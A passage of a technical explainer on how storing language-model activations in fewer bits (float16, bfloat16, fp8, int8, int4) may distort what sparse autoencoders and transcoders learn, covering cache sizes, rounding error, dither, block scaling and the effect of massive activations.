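# Whether lossy storage of model activations distorts what sparse dictionaries find

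## What are stored activations, and why are they saved with fewer bits?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers study the intermediate lists, called activations, to learn what the model is computing. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions, a few of which add up to approximate any given activation. Training a dictionary takes tens of millions to billions of activations. Many teams compute them once, write them to disk and read them back whenever they train. The files are enormous, and saving each number with fewer bits than the model or the trainer could use makes them smaller. This is done by quantisation, which rounds each number to the nearest value on a coarse grid, so the numbers read back are slightly wrong. Few people have directly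 tested whether quantisation changes what the dictionary finds.

### From activation to latent

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one token position and one place in the network. Each of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each position separately. Both sublayers add their results to the residual stream, a running total passed from one layer to the next. Researchers can record activations at either sublayer or in the residual stream. Each residual stream activation in this model has 3,584 coordinates, so a thousand-token document yields a thousand vectors of that length at every layer.

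The coordinates mean little when read one at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, from which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, start, a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a one-layer network that tries to recover those directions. For an activation x, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write its encoder and decoder as

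f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The vector f(x) is much longer than x: between about 16,000 and a million entries in Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each entry is one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. (Many papers call latents "features". It is clearer to keep that word for the concept a latent is meant to capture, since the two need not coincide.) Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

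L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the number of active latents. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' values instead.

The activation x is both the encoder's input and the target in the loss. If a rounded copy replaces x, the SAE learns to reproduce that copy, including its rounding errors, and the training loss does not measure how far the copy is from the original.

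The function σ varies between designs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. A later variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number over a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU, used in Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets all others to zero.

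Suppose four latents have encoder values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 0.9 and the 0.4. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps the 0.9 and the 0.3. Both rules have a hard cutoff, which is one way a small rounding error can matter. A small change in x only slightly changes the value of a latent far from the cutoff, but it can switch a latent near the cutoff on or off.

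### How researchers judge a dictionary

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, usually somewhere between ten and a few hundred. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary reconstructs:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation over the dataset. Subtracting explained variance from one gives the unexplained fraction. Researchers also put the reconstruction x̂ back into the running model in place of x and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues use that rise in loss as their main measure of fidelity, because an error that is small in the activation can still be large in its effects.

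Sparse dictionaries leave much of the variance in activations unexplained even when the activations haven't been rounded. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with 32 active latents per token on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The explained variance levelled off at 0.64 to 0.72, depending on dictionary size and training budget. For a set of Gemma Scope SAEs, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an unexplained fraction of 0.06 at layer 0 and 0.53 at layer 22, measured on its own task prompts. A rounding error of a fraction of a percent is small next to these gaps and may well be harmless, but explained variance is an average over every token, so rounding could break a latent that fires once in a million tokens without changing that average.

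A dead latent never or almost never activates on a large sample of tokens. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones. With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic data, latents classified as dead still fired occasionally, but far less often than needed to count as live.

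### Transcoders and circuits

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it approximates a computation rather than describing a state of the model. It takes the input of an MLP sublayer and predicts that sublayer's output, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) expresses as a sparse sum of learned vectors. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the latents computed from the input of one MLP layer help to predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open software library for training CLTs. It explains that CLTs are designed this way because similar features tend to recur in many layers, and using one dictionary per layer represents the same concept repeatedly as separate latents.

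Transcoders are popular because they make circuits easier to trace. A circuit is a set of latents, and the influences between them, that accounts for some behaviour of the model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that holding the attention patterns fixed makes the direct connections between transcoder latents linear, so the influence of one latent on another is simple to compute. *Circuit Tracing* applied this idea to an 18-layer language model, using a CLT in place of the MLP layers. The result is an attribution graph, which shows which latents influence other latents and the output on one prompt.

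Researchers also build circuits from SAE latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one and scores only the latents whose activation differs between the two. Out of 425,984 latents across 26 layers, about 10,700 to 31,100 received a score on each example. A circuit claim therefore depends on the values of particular latents on particular prompts, which makes it more sensitive to errors than average reconstruction is.

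### Why anyone stores activations

The model under study is usually far bigger than the dictionary, so most of the compute for each training example goes to running the model. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. A node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so the job would occupy ten such nodes for six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Without an activation cache (a stored set of activations, written once and read many times), every further pass over the same tokens would take about another 480 GPU-hours.

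Researchers train many dictionaries because nobody knows in advance which size or sparsity will work best. Koriagin and colleagues point out that one pass through the model can supply activations for many sizes, sparsities and designs. Gemma Scope has more than 2,000 SAEs at about 210 sites, so each site's stored activations were used to train roughly ten released dictionaries, plus any tuning runs. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

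Storing activations also makes it possible to shuffle them before training. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* explains that this is necessary because SAEs can pick up spurious patterns from the order of their training data. Anthropic also reads its cache a second time to find the text examples that activate each latent most strongly. People look at those examples to decide what a latent means.

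Caching activations isn't always the better choice. Lieberum and colleagues would generate them during training if disk space were tight, if fast reading were impossible, or if they knew the exact settings beforehand. Draye and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their library, where writing the cache takes extra time once and saves time overall only if the cache is reused enough.

### How large the files are

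The size of a cache is a product of three numbers:

tokens × width × bytes per number

Gemma Scope trained most of its SAEs on 8 billion tokens and stored every number in 32 bits, which is 4 bytes. For the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, that makes

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 ≈ 115 trillion bytes

or 104 tebibytes (a tebibyte, TiB, is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about a tenth more than a terabyte). Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 100 TiB. Two bytes per number would bring the same site down to 52 TiB and one byte to 26.

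The team recorded three sites in each of the 42 layers of the 9B model and the 26 layers of the 2B model, 204 in all, and reports a total of about 17 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each). The same multiplication, using a width of 2,304 for the smaller model and the residual stream's width at every site, gives just under 18 PiB, close to the reported total. Some SAEs needed 16 billion tokens and a few came from a 27B model, which brought the amount on disk to about 20 PiB. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor project, reports about five times as much, roughly 110 petabytes, for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

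Other groups have saved space. Anthropic describes an early dataset of 100 billion data points at one kilobyte each, or 100 TB in total, from its work on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. If the data points are activations of those neurons, each number took two bytes. The activations Goodfire collected from Kimi K2 Thinking filled about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Draye and colleagues went furthest, reducing about 20 TB to around 4 TB by rounding each number to an 8-bit integer and compressing the result. Their data covered only 300 million tokens from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, but it took so much space because they were building a CLT, which needs activations from every layer at once.

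The model fixes the width. Token count can be reduced, for example by replaying a smaller cache several times. Bytes per number is the easiest of the three factors to change, since changing it takes only a line or two of code and leaves the rest of the training set-up unchanged.

### Reading speed

Using fewer bits saves disk space and also reduces how much data must be read per second during training. A dictionary is a shallow network that processes a batch very quickly, and each example is a vector of thousands of numbers, whereas a language model in training reads one integer per token. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of activations from Gemma 2 9B in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, with an SAE of 131,000 latents. At their batch size of 4,096, that is 59 megabytes every 45 milliseconds, or about 1.2 GiB per second, which agrees with their statement that one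 SAE on this model needs more than 1 GiB/s of disk reads. Several SAEs training at once need several times that, so the team used shared servers that read each stretch of data once and sent it to all the training jobs for that site.

The same limit appeared at a much smaller scale, in an SAE training run on GPT-2 small. Its builders stored activations for 678 million tokens in Amazon's cloud, at about 350 tokens per megabyte, or four bytes per number for a model of width 768. Reading speed didn't limit training with an ordinary TopK SAE of 24,576 latents, because their modest GPU could use only about 50 MB per second. When they switched to a design that splits the latents into groups and sends each activation to just one group, the GPU could use about 550 MB per second, but the standard download tools never sustained more than 250. Custom code that fetched many pieces in parallel exceeded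 1,000 MB per second, and the SAE finished 300 million activations in 26 minutes.

So whether reading activations slows training depends on the dictionary and the chip as much as on the disk. When it does, halving the bits per number halves the required read speed. With two-byte numbers, the GPT-2 run would have needed about 275 MB per second, close to what the standard tools could already deliver.

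### Four places where rounding can enter

Storage is one of four points where numbers can lose precision between a model and a claim about it. The question here is only about storage, but most of the published evidence is about the other three.

Rounding may happen in the model's forward pass, before the activations are recorded. Models commonly run in 16-bit arithmetic, and some people quantise them further to make them cheaper to run. An error made at one layer then passes through all the later ones, and the dictionary is trained on an accurate record of this slightly different model.

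With a cache, by contrast, the model runs as before and only the copy on disk is less precise. The rounding errors are fixed once the file is saved, so they are the same in every training run and every repeat pass over the data. When a researcher later applies the trained dictionary to the live model, the activations lack that rounding and so differ slightly from the data the dictionary was trained on. The 8-bit cache of Draye and colleagues is an example.

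Training the dictionary can also use fewer bits. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, compares eleven precision recipes, which vary the SAE's weights, its matrix multiplications and the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight. The model processed the text during training, so there was no activation cache to round. The serious problems came from the optimiser's averages, which have no counterpart in stored activations.

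Precision can also be reduced later, when a finished dictionary is used. Lieberum and colleagues compared their SAEs in 32-bit precision with the same SAEs in a 16-bit format, changing the language model's weights along with them, and saw a negligible difference in how well the model predicted text. Because those SAEs had learned from 32-bit activations in 32-bit arithmetic, the result supports running them at lower precision but doesn't show what a dictionary would have learned from a 16-bit cache. The *Gemma Scope* report's open problems include how far SAEs can be quantised, "both for inference and training", but not the precision of the stored activations.

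## How does each number format change a stored activation?

Researchers can store an activation as floating-point numbers or as integers. In a floating-point format, the rounding error grows with the value's magnitude. An integer format has evenly spaced values, so a coordinate of 0.05 can have as large an error as a coordinate of 6. Two formats with the same number of bits can therefore distort the same vector quite differently.

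### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction, with the value

± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

where the fraction is in binary. The exponent selects a range between two neighbouring powers of two. The fraction selects one of 2^M evenly spaced values in that range, where M is the number of fraction bits. Between 8,192 and 16,384, which are 2¹³ and 2¹⁴, neighbouring values are 2^(13−M) apart. That gap is 64 in bfloat16 (7 fraction bits), 8 in float16 (10 bits) and about 0.001 in float32 (23 bits). It doubles in the next range up and halves in the next range down, so the error stays roughly constant as a percentage of the value.

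| Format | Bits | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 8 and 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% of the value |
| float16 | 16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% of the value |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 and 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% of the value |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 and 3 | 448 | 6% of the value |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 11% of the value |
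| int8 | 8 | none | 127 steps | 0.4% of the largest value in the group |
| int4 | 4 | none | 7 steps | 7% of the largest value in the group |

Float16 and bfloat16 divide their 16 bits differently between precision and range. Float16 is eight times more precise, but its largest finite value is 65,504. Anything from 65,520 upwards rounds to infinity, and a single infinite coordinate makes the whole batch's reconstruction error infinite. Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as float32, so it covers nearly the same range. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes bfloat16 as the common choice for activations when running language models.

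*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines the two 8-bit formats in the table. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations, and E5M2, which has more range and less precision, for gradients. The largest value E4M3 can hold is 448, so software normally multiplies the numbers by a scale factor that brings the largest of them close to 448 before storing them, then divides by the same factor after reading them. Any number still above 448 after scaling is stored as 448.

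The scale factor matters most in the residual stream. In one test, a 16-bit GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 10.19 (lower means better text prediction). Converting the model to the fp8 format E4M3, including its residual connections, raised perplexity to 12.59 when tensors (arrays of numbers) had no separate scales. Giving each tensor its own scale reduced it to 10.44. This test rounded numbers inside the running model, not in a stored copy.

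### Integer grids

An integer format needs a step size s, the distance between neighbouring values on the grid. Symmetric round-to-nearest quantisation with b bits takes it from the largest absolute value in the group:

s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

x̂ = s · round(x / s)

The file stores each value x as an integer code, round(x / s), along with one copy of the scale s for the group. The codes run from −127 to 127 at 8 bits and from −7 to 7 at 4 bits.

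Take the vector (0.30, −1.20, 0.05, 6.35). At 8 bits the step is 6.35 / 127 = 0.05, and the codes are 6, −24, 1 and 127. Nothing is lost, but only because all four numbers happen to be multiples of 0.05. At 4 bits the step is 6.35 / 7 ≈ 0.91 and the codes are 0, −1, 0 and 7. Here is the vector after storage in each format, with no scale factor for the floating-point ones:

| Format | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.05 | 6.35 |
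|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.3000 | −1.2002 | 0.0500 | 6.3516 |
| bfloat16 | 0.3008 | −1.2031 | 0.0500 | 6.3438 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 0.3125 | −1.2500 | 0.0508 | 6.5000 |
| int8 | 0.3000 | −1.2000 | 0.0500 | 6.3500 |
| int4 | 0 | −0.9071 | 0 | 6.3500 |

E4M3 makes its largest error on 6.35 and its smallest on 0.05. The 4-bit grid keeps 6.35 exactly but rounds both small numbers to zero. Its squared error is still only 0.4% of the vector's squared length, because nearly all of that length comes from the one large coordinate. An average of squared errors would therefore barely reflect the loss of half the coordinates.

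Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, split the error of an integer grid into three parts:

- Deadzone error affects values smaller than half a step. They become zero, so the error is the whole value. In the 4-bit example this happens to 0.30 and 0.05.
- Grid error is the ordinary rounding error of the larger values, such as the 0.29 by which −1.20 moves.
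- Clipping error affects values beyond the end of the grid, which shrink to the largest value the grid can hold.

The formula above never clips, because the largest value always fits. Some quantisers clip deliberately by multiplying the step by a clipping ratio below one. With a ratio of 0.5, the 4-bit step in the example falls to 0.45. The 0.30 then comes back as 0.45 instead of 0, but 6.35 is clipped to 3.18. Clipping adds more error than it removes in this four-coordinate example, but a real activation has thousands of coordinates, and the benefit of a finer step for all of them can outweigh the damage to a few. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantised the inputs of every linear layer in four running models to 4 bits, after a rotation that evened out the coordinates. The ratios with the best perplexity were between 0.60 and 0.75.

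8-bit integers and 8-bit floats differ most in their deadzone, the range of values near zero that get rounded to zero. Int8 rounds a value to zero if its magnitude is below 1/254 of the largest, and int4 does so below 1/14. E4M3, with the largest magnitude scaled to 448, does so only below about 1/459,000.

### When rounding error behaves like noise

The standard model of quantisation treats the error as random noise, equally likely to lie anywhere between minus half a step and plus half a step. Such an error averages zero, and its variance is

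s² / 12

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, combine this with the formula for the step. If κ is the vector's crest factor (its largest absolute value divided by its root-mean-square value), the squared error as a share of the vector's squared length is about

κ² / (12 · (2^(b−1) − 1)²)

Vectors whose entries follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution have crest factors of about 4 at the widths found in language models. For these vectors, the formula gives an error of 0.008% at 8 bits and 2.7% at 4 bits. Each extra bit divides the error by roughly four.

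For floating point, the corresponding share is 1 / (24 · 4^M) whatever the crest factor, as long as few values lie at the very bottom of the format's range. This is 0.0003% for bfloat16 and 0.07% for E4M3. On Gaussian vectors, int8's share is about one-eighth of E4M3's, but this advantage shrinks as the crest factor rises and disappears at about 11. Chen and colleagues put the crossover at 7.55 for formats whose scale factors must be powers of two.

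*FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) reports that int8 is slightly less accurate on normally distributed values than an fp8 variant with only two exponent bits, and that a few outliers are enough to favour floating point. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) reports that, on data with outliers, E4M3 gives less error than int8, but E5M2, which has too few fraction bits, gives more. When Micikevicius and colleagues quantised their GPT-3 model's weights and activations after training, with one scale per activation tensor, perplexity rose from 10.19 to 10.29 in E4M3 and to 12.74 in int8.

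The noise model works well when the values spread smoothly over many steps, and it can also work at 4 bits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured layer inputs that had crest factors of 3.5 to 3.9 after rotation. For these crest factors, the formula predicts errors of 2.1% to 2.6%, the same range they measured.

The formula fails when most values are smaller than half a step. At a crest factor of 30, it predicts a 4-bit error of 153%, which is impossible because rounding to nearest never changes a number by more than its own size. In the five models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu studied, the vectors entering the last matrix multiplication of the MLP had average crest factors between 27 and 47 without rotation. Rounding to 4 bits turned 93% to 98% of their values into zero, and those values had held 19% to 31% of the squared length. This error isn't random, because it always pulls the value towards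 zero.

An error's variance can be a poor guide to its effects. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the residual stream at one block of a running model and checked whether the model could still copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. With 3-bit rounding, the models kept 0.1% of their original accuracy. They kept 68% with Gaussian noise of the same size in each coordinate, and 70% when the signs of the real rounding errors were randomly flipped. These are medians over four model families and three depths. At 4 bits, the real rounding error still left 68%. The experiment measured what a model can do with rounded activations, rather than what a dictionary learns from them.

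A dictionary learns each direction from many activations, so independent errors tend to average out, but systematic errors don't. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (Rapp, Dawson and Goyal, 2018) describes the simplest case, repeated measurement of a fixed quantity with an instrument whose step is much larger than the natural variation. Nearly every reading is then identical, so the average of a thousand readings is no better than one. If some concept always adds between 0.2 and 0.4 to a coordinate that is otherwise near zero, and the step is 0.91, the cache contains a zero there every time, and collecting more tokens won't recover the value.

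### Stochastic rounding and dither

One remedy is stochastic rounding. If x lies a fraction f of the way from one grid value to the next, this method rounds x up with probability f and down with probability 1 − f. *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (2025) defines it as adding a random number between 0 and 1 to f and rounding up if the sum reaches 1. *Stochastic rounding variance and probabilistic bounds* (2022) traces the idea to John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine in the 1950s.

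The average stored value is

(1 − f) · lower + f · upper = x

so the error averages zero for every x, including values in the deadzone. The price is a larger variance, f(1 − f)s². Averaged over all positions between two grid values, that is s²/6, twice the figure for rounding to nearest.

In the 4-bit example, 0.30 is about a third of the way from 0 to 0.91. Rounding to nearest always stores 0, with a squared error of 0.09. Stochastic rounding stores 0.91 about a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so the stored values average 0.30, but the mean squared error is 0.18.

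Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that stochastic rounding to 4 bits harmed running models more than rounding to nearest did, on all four models they tested and with all three random seeds for each. On Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity was 7.46 without quantisation, 8.42 with rounding to nearest and 10.11 with stochastic rounding. But a running model has to use each rounded activation immediately, while dictionary training can average over millions, so the lower bias of stochastic rounding might help more in training. Because the errors in a cache are fixed, the averaging has to be over different tokens.

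Dither is a related technique that adds a small random number d to the value before rounding. In the subtractive version, which Rapp and colleagues study, the same number comes off again afterwards:

x̂ = q(x + d) − d

Here q is rounding to nearest and d is uniform between −s/2 and s/2. As long as x + d stays within the grid, the error is uniform and independent of x, with a variance of exactly s²/12. Dither therefore makes the standard noise model true even when the step is coarse. Leaving out the subtraction gives stochastic rounding, which doubles the average variance. Reading the cache requires the same values of d, which can be recreated from a saved random number generator seed.

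Subtractive dither has a drawback as well, because it increases the error on small values. In the 4-bit example, rounding 0.05 to zero gives a squared error of 0.0025, while dither gives an average squared error of 0.069. Rapp and colleagues also find that dither stops being useful when the natural variation of the data exceeds about a third of a step, because that variation already spreads the readings over several grid values.

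### How many numbers share a step

Since the largest value in a group sets the step, the choice of group matters as much as the number of bits. Suppose a cache also contains a much smaller activation, (0.04, −0.10, 0.02, 0.12). If the whole layer shares one 8-bit step, that step is still 0.05, and the small activation comes back as (0.05, −0.10, 0, 0.10). If each token has its own step, the small activation's step is about 0.0009, and no coordinate is off by more than 0.0005.

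With a separate step per token, a large coordinate can still reduce the precision of small coordinates in the same vector. One of two common ways to prevent this is to use a step per channel, meaning one for each coordinate, shared by all tokens. A coordinate that is always large then no longer coarsens the others, but the program must estimate each coordinate's range before it writes the file, and one extreme token can widen the step for every other token in that coordinate.

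The second is to cut each vector into short blocks, each with its own step size. With blocks of two at 4 bits, the example vector comes back as (0.34, −1.20, 0, 6.35). The step for 0.30 and −1.20 is now 0.17, and only 0.05, which shares a block with 6.35, is still rounded to 0.

Chen and colleagues measured how block size affects the crest factor (the ratio of the largest magnitude to the root mean square) of the weights, activations and gradients in Llama-3.1-8B. The median was 6.2 with one scale per channel, 2.48 in blocks of 32 and 2.16 in blocks of 16. Because the error grows with the square of the crest factor, moving from one scale per channel to blocks of 32 cuts the error about sixfold at those medians. The number of values that share a scale also affects how closely the error resembles noise. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared the perplexity from real rounding with the perplexity from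 noise of equal size. At the same number of bits, the ratio of the two differed by orders of magnitude between one scale per token and one per tensor.

Smaller groups need more scales. In Gemma 2 9B, a 16-bit scale for each token adds 0.004 bits per number, and one for each block of 32 numbers adds half a bit. The industry-standard MX formats use an 8-bit scale per block of 32, which adds a quarter of a bit per number, but the scale must be a power of two. The step can therefore be up to twice as wide as necessary, and the squared error up to four times as large.

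Computing the scale can also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues divided random numbers by 127 to get a scale for each, then divided each number by its scale, which should always give a code of 127. In bfloat16, 17% of the codes came out as 128 instead, compared with none in float32. A signed 8-bit integer can't hold 128, so without a clipping step the code can wrap around to −128, which flips the sign of the largest coordinate in the group. Computing the scale in float32 and limiting the codes to ±127 avoids the problem.

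### Compressing the integer codes

After rounding, a general-purpose compressor such as zstd can shrink the file further without adding error, because decompression returns exactly the same integer codes. It replaces repeated sequences with short references and then applies entropy coding, which gives frequent codes short bit strings and rare codes long ones. If four codes occur with frequencies of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, strings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits average 1.75 bits per code, compared with 2 bits for fixed-length strings.

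Draye and colleagues' 8-bit cache shrank about fivefold. Rounding to 8 bits gives a twofold reduction if the numbers originally had 16 bits, or fourfold if they had 32, so compression must have accounted for the rest of the reduction.

Entropy coding saves more when the codes are distributed less evenly. For Gaussian values with a crest factor of 4, 8-bit codes carry about 7 bits of information each, so entropy coding can save only about 1 bit per code. At a crest factor of 30, they carry at most about 4.1 bits each because most codes are close to zero. If 95% of the codes in a 4-bit cache are zero, they carry less than half a bit each on average. If an integer cache compresses unusually well, its step may therefore have been too coarse for most of the coordinates.

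## Why do a few very large values decide how much is lost?

A single extreme value can stretch the range of an integer grid so far that the other numbers are left with only a few levels. Language models produce such values in most of their layers. Some occur in a coordinate that is large on most tokens, while others occur on only a handful of tokens, and the two kinds damage a cache differently.

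### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the activation vector that is far larger than the others on most tokens. *BERT Busters* (2021) identified such coordinates in BERT, an early Google language model, using the weights of LayerNorm, which rescales each layer's output. It selected coordinates whose scaling weight and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Disabling these few coordinates greatly reduced accuracy. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked them to how often tokens occur in text.

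*LLM.int8()* (2022) made very large activation values, called outliers, a central concern of quantisation. It linked their appearance to model size and showed that 8-bit quantisation works well only if it handles them properly. It counts a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this criterion to 100 text sequences and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B.

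The same paper described massive activations, which are rarer and more extreme. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates at particular tokens, typically the first in a sequence. The paper loosely defines them as values with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline. In the two LLaMA2 models, none of the outlier dimensions was a coordinate with massive activations.

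| Model | Largest value | 100th largest | Median | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 10.6 | 0.2 | First token, first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 16.6 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 90.8 | 0.3 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" |

The largest activations in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma 3 that are too large for float16.

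### Where the large values come from

Massive activations appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they are absent until layer 2, then stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two sublayers near the start of the model, mainly MLPs. For a few output coordinates, such an MLP computes approximately

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

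where h is the normalised input, s is a direction that all these coordinates share, and λ is very large. When h lines up with s, all of them become huge at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The values stay in the residual stream until sublayers near the end of the model add almost equal values with the opposite sign. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens, and that its position is fixed for each model.

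The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns it towards s. In all seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in many attention heads.

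This position effect may explain why two papers appear to disagree about Llama 3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 in that model, compared with around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations at the first position for 99.8% of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary. The most likely explanation is that *Model Internal Sleuthing* did not sample that position. A researcher who checks the range of a few mid-sentence tokens before choosing a format could also miss these large values.

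Trained models depend on these values, although the values carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity became infinite, but it stayed at 5.47 when they set the activations to their averages over 100 sequences. The model uses these activations as constants, partly to give attention heads a token on which to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that this pattern, called an attention sink, consistently appears in the layers after massive activations begin. An integer cache therefore loses most of its precision by storing values that are nearly constant.

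Their size depends heavily on how the model was trained. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, with these results:

| Training setup | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation after each sublayer | 520 | 9.8 |

Several papers trace outliers to Adam, the usual optimiser, which scales the update of each weight separately. *S2D* (2026) summarises evidence that models trained with plain gradient descent have much milder outliers, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the same explanation with evidence of how the values develop during training. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their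 answers, and massive activations re-emerged inside it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports them in newer designs too. Neither model size nor quality predicts the range of values, so anyone building a cache has to measure it for each model and layer.

### One outlier among 2,304 coordinates

When a vector is stored as int8 with one scale, the step between stored values is the vector's largest magnitude divided by 127, and any value smaller than half a step becomes zero. For example, a vector might have 2,304 ordinary coordinates (the width of Gemma 2 2B), drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, plus one outlier. If the outlier is 60, the step is 60 / 127 = 0.47, and every value below 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero. If the outlier is 600, the step is 4.7 and the cutoff is 2.4.

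| Outlier | Step | Ordinary coordinates that become zero | Squared error, share of whole vector | Squared error, share of ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1% | 0.007% | 0.007% |
| 60 | 0.47 | 19% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 600 | 4.7 | 98% | 0.6% | 94% |

The outlier of 600 erases nearly everything else in the vector, yet the overall error is slightly smaller than with an outlier of 60. The outlier accounts for 99.4% of the squared length and is recovered exactly, so losing almost all of the rest produces an error of only 0.6%.

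The loss can also be counted in bits. Without an outlier, the largest of the 2,304 values would be about 3.7. An outlier of 60 is 16 times as large, so the ordinary coordinates lose four of their eight bits. With an outlier of 600, they lose more than seven. An 8-bit float would be far more accurate here. With the outlier scaled to the top of its range, E4M3 stores all but the smallest 2% of the ordinary coordinates to within about 6%.

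Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same kind of masking in SAEs, without any integer rounding. They studied the middle layers of ten models and measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component, the single direction in which the activations vary most. The share ranged from 70% to 99.9%. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

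unexplained fraction outside it ≈ overall unexplained fraction / (1 − w)

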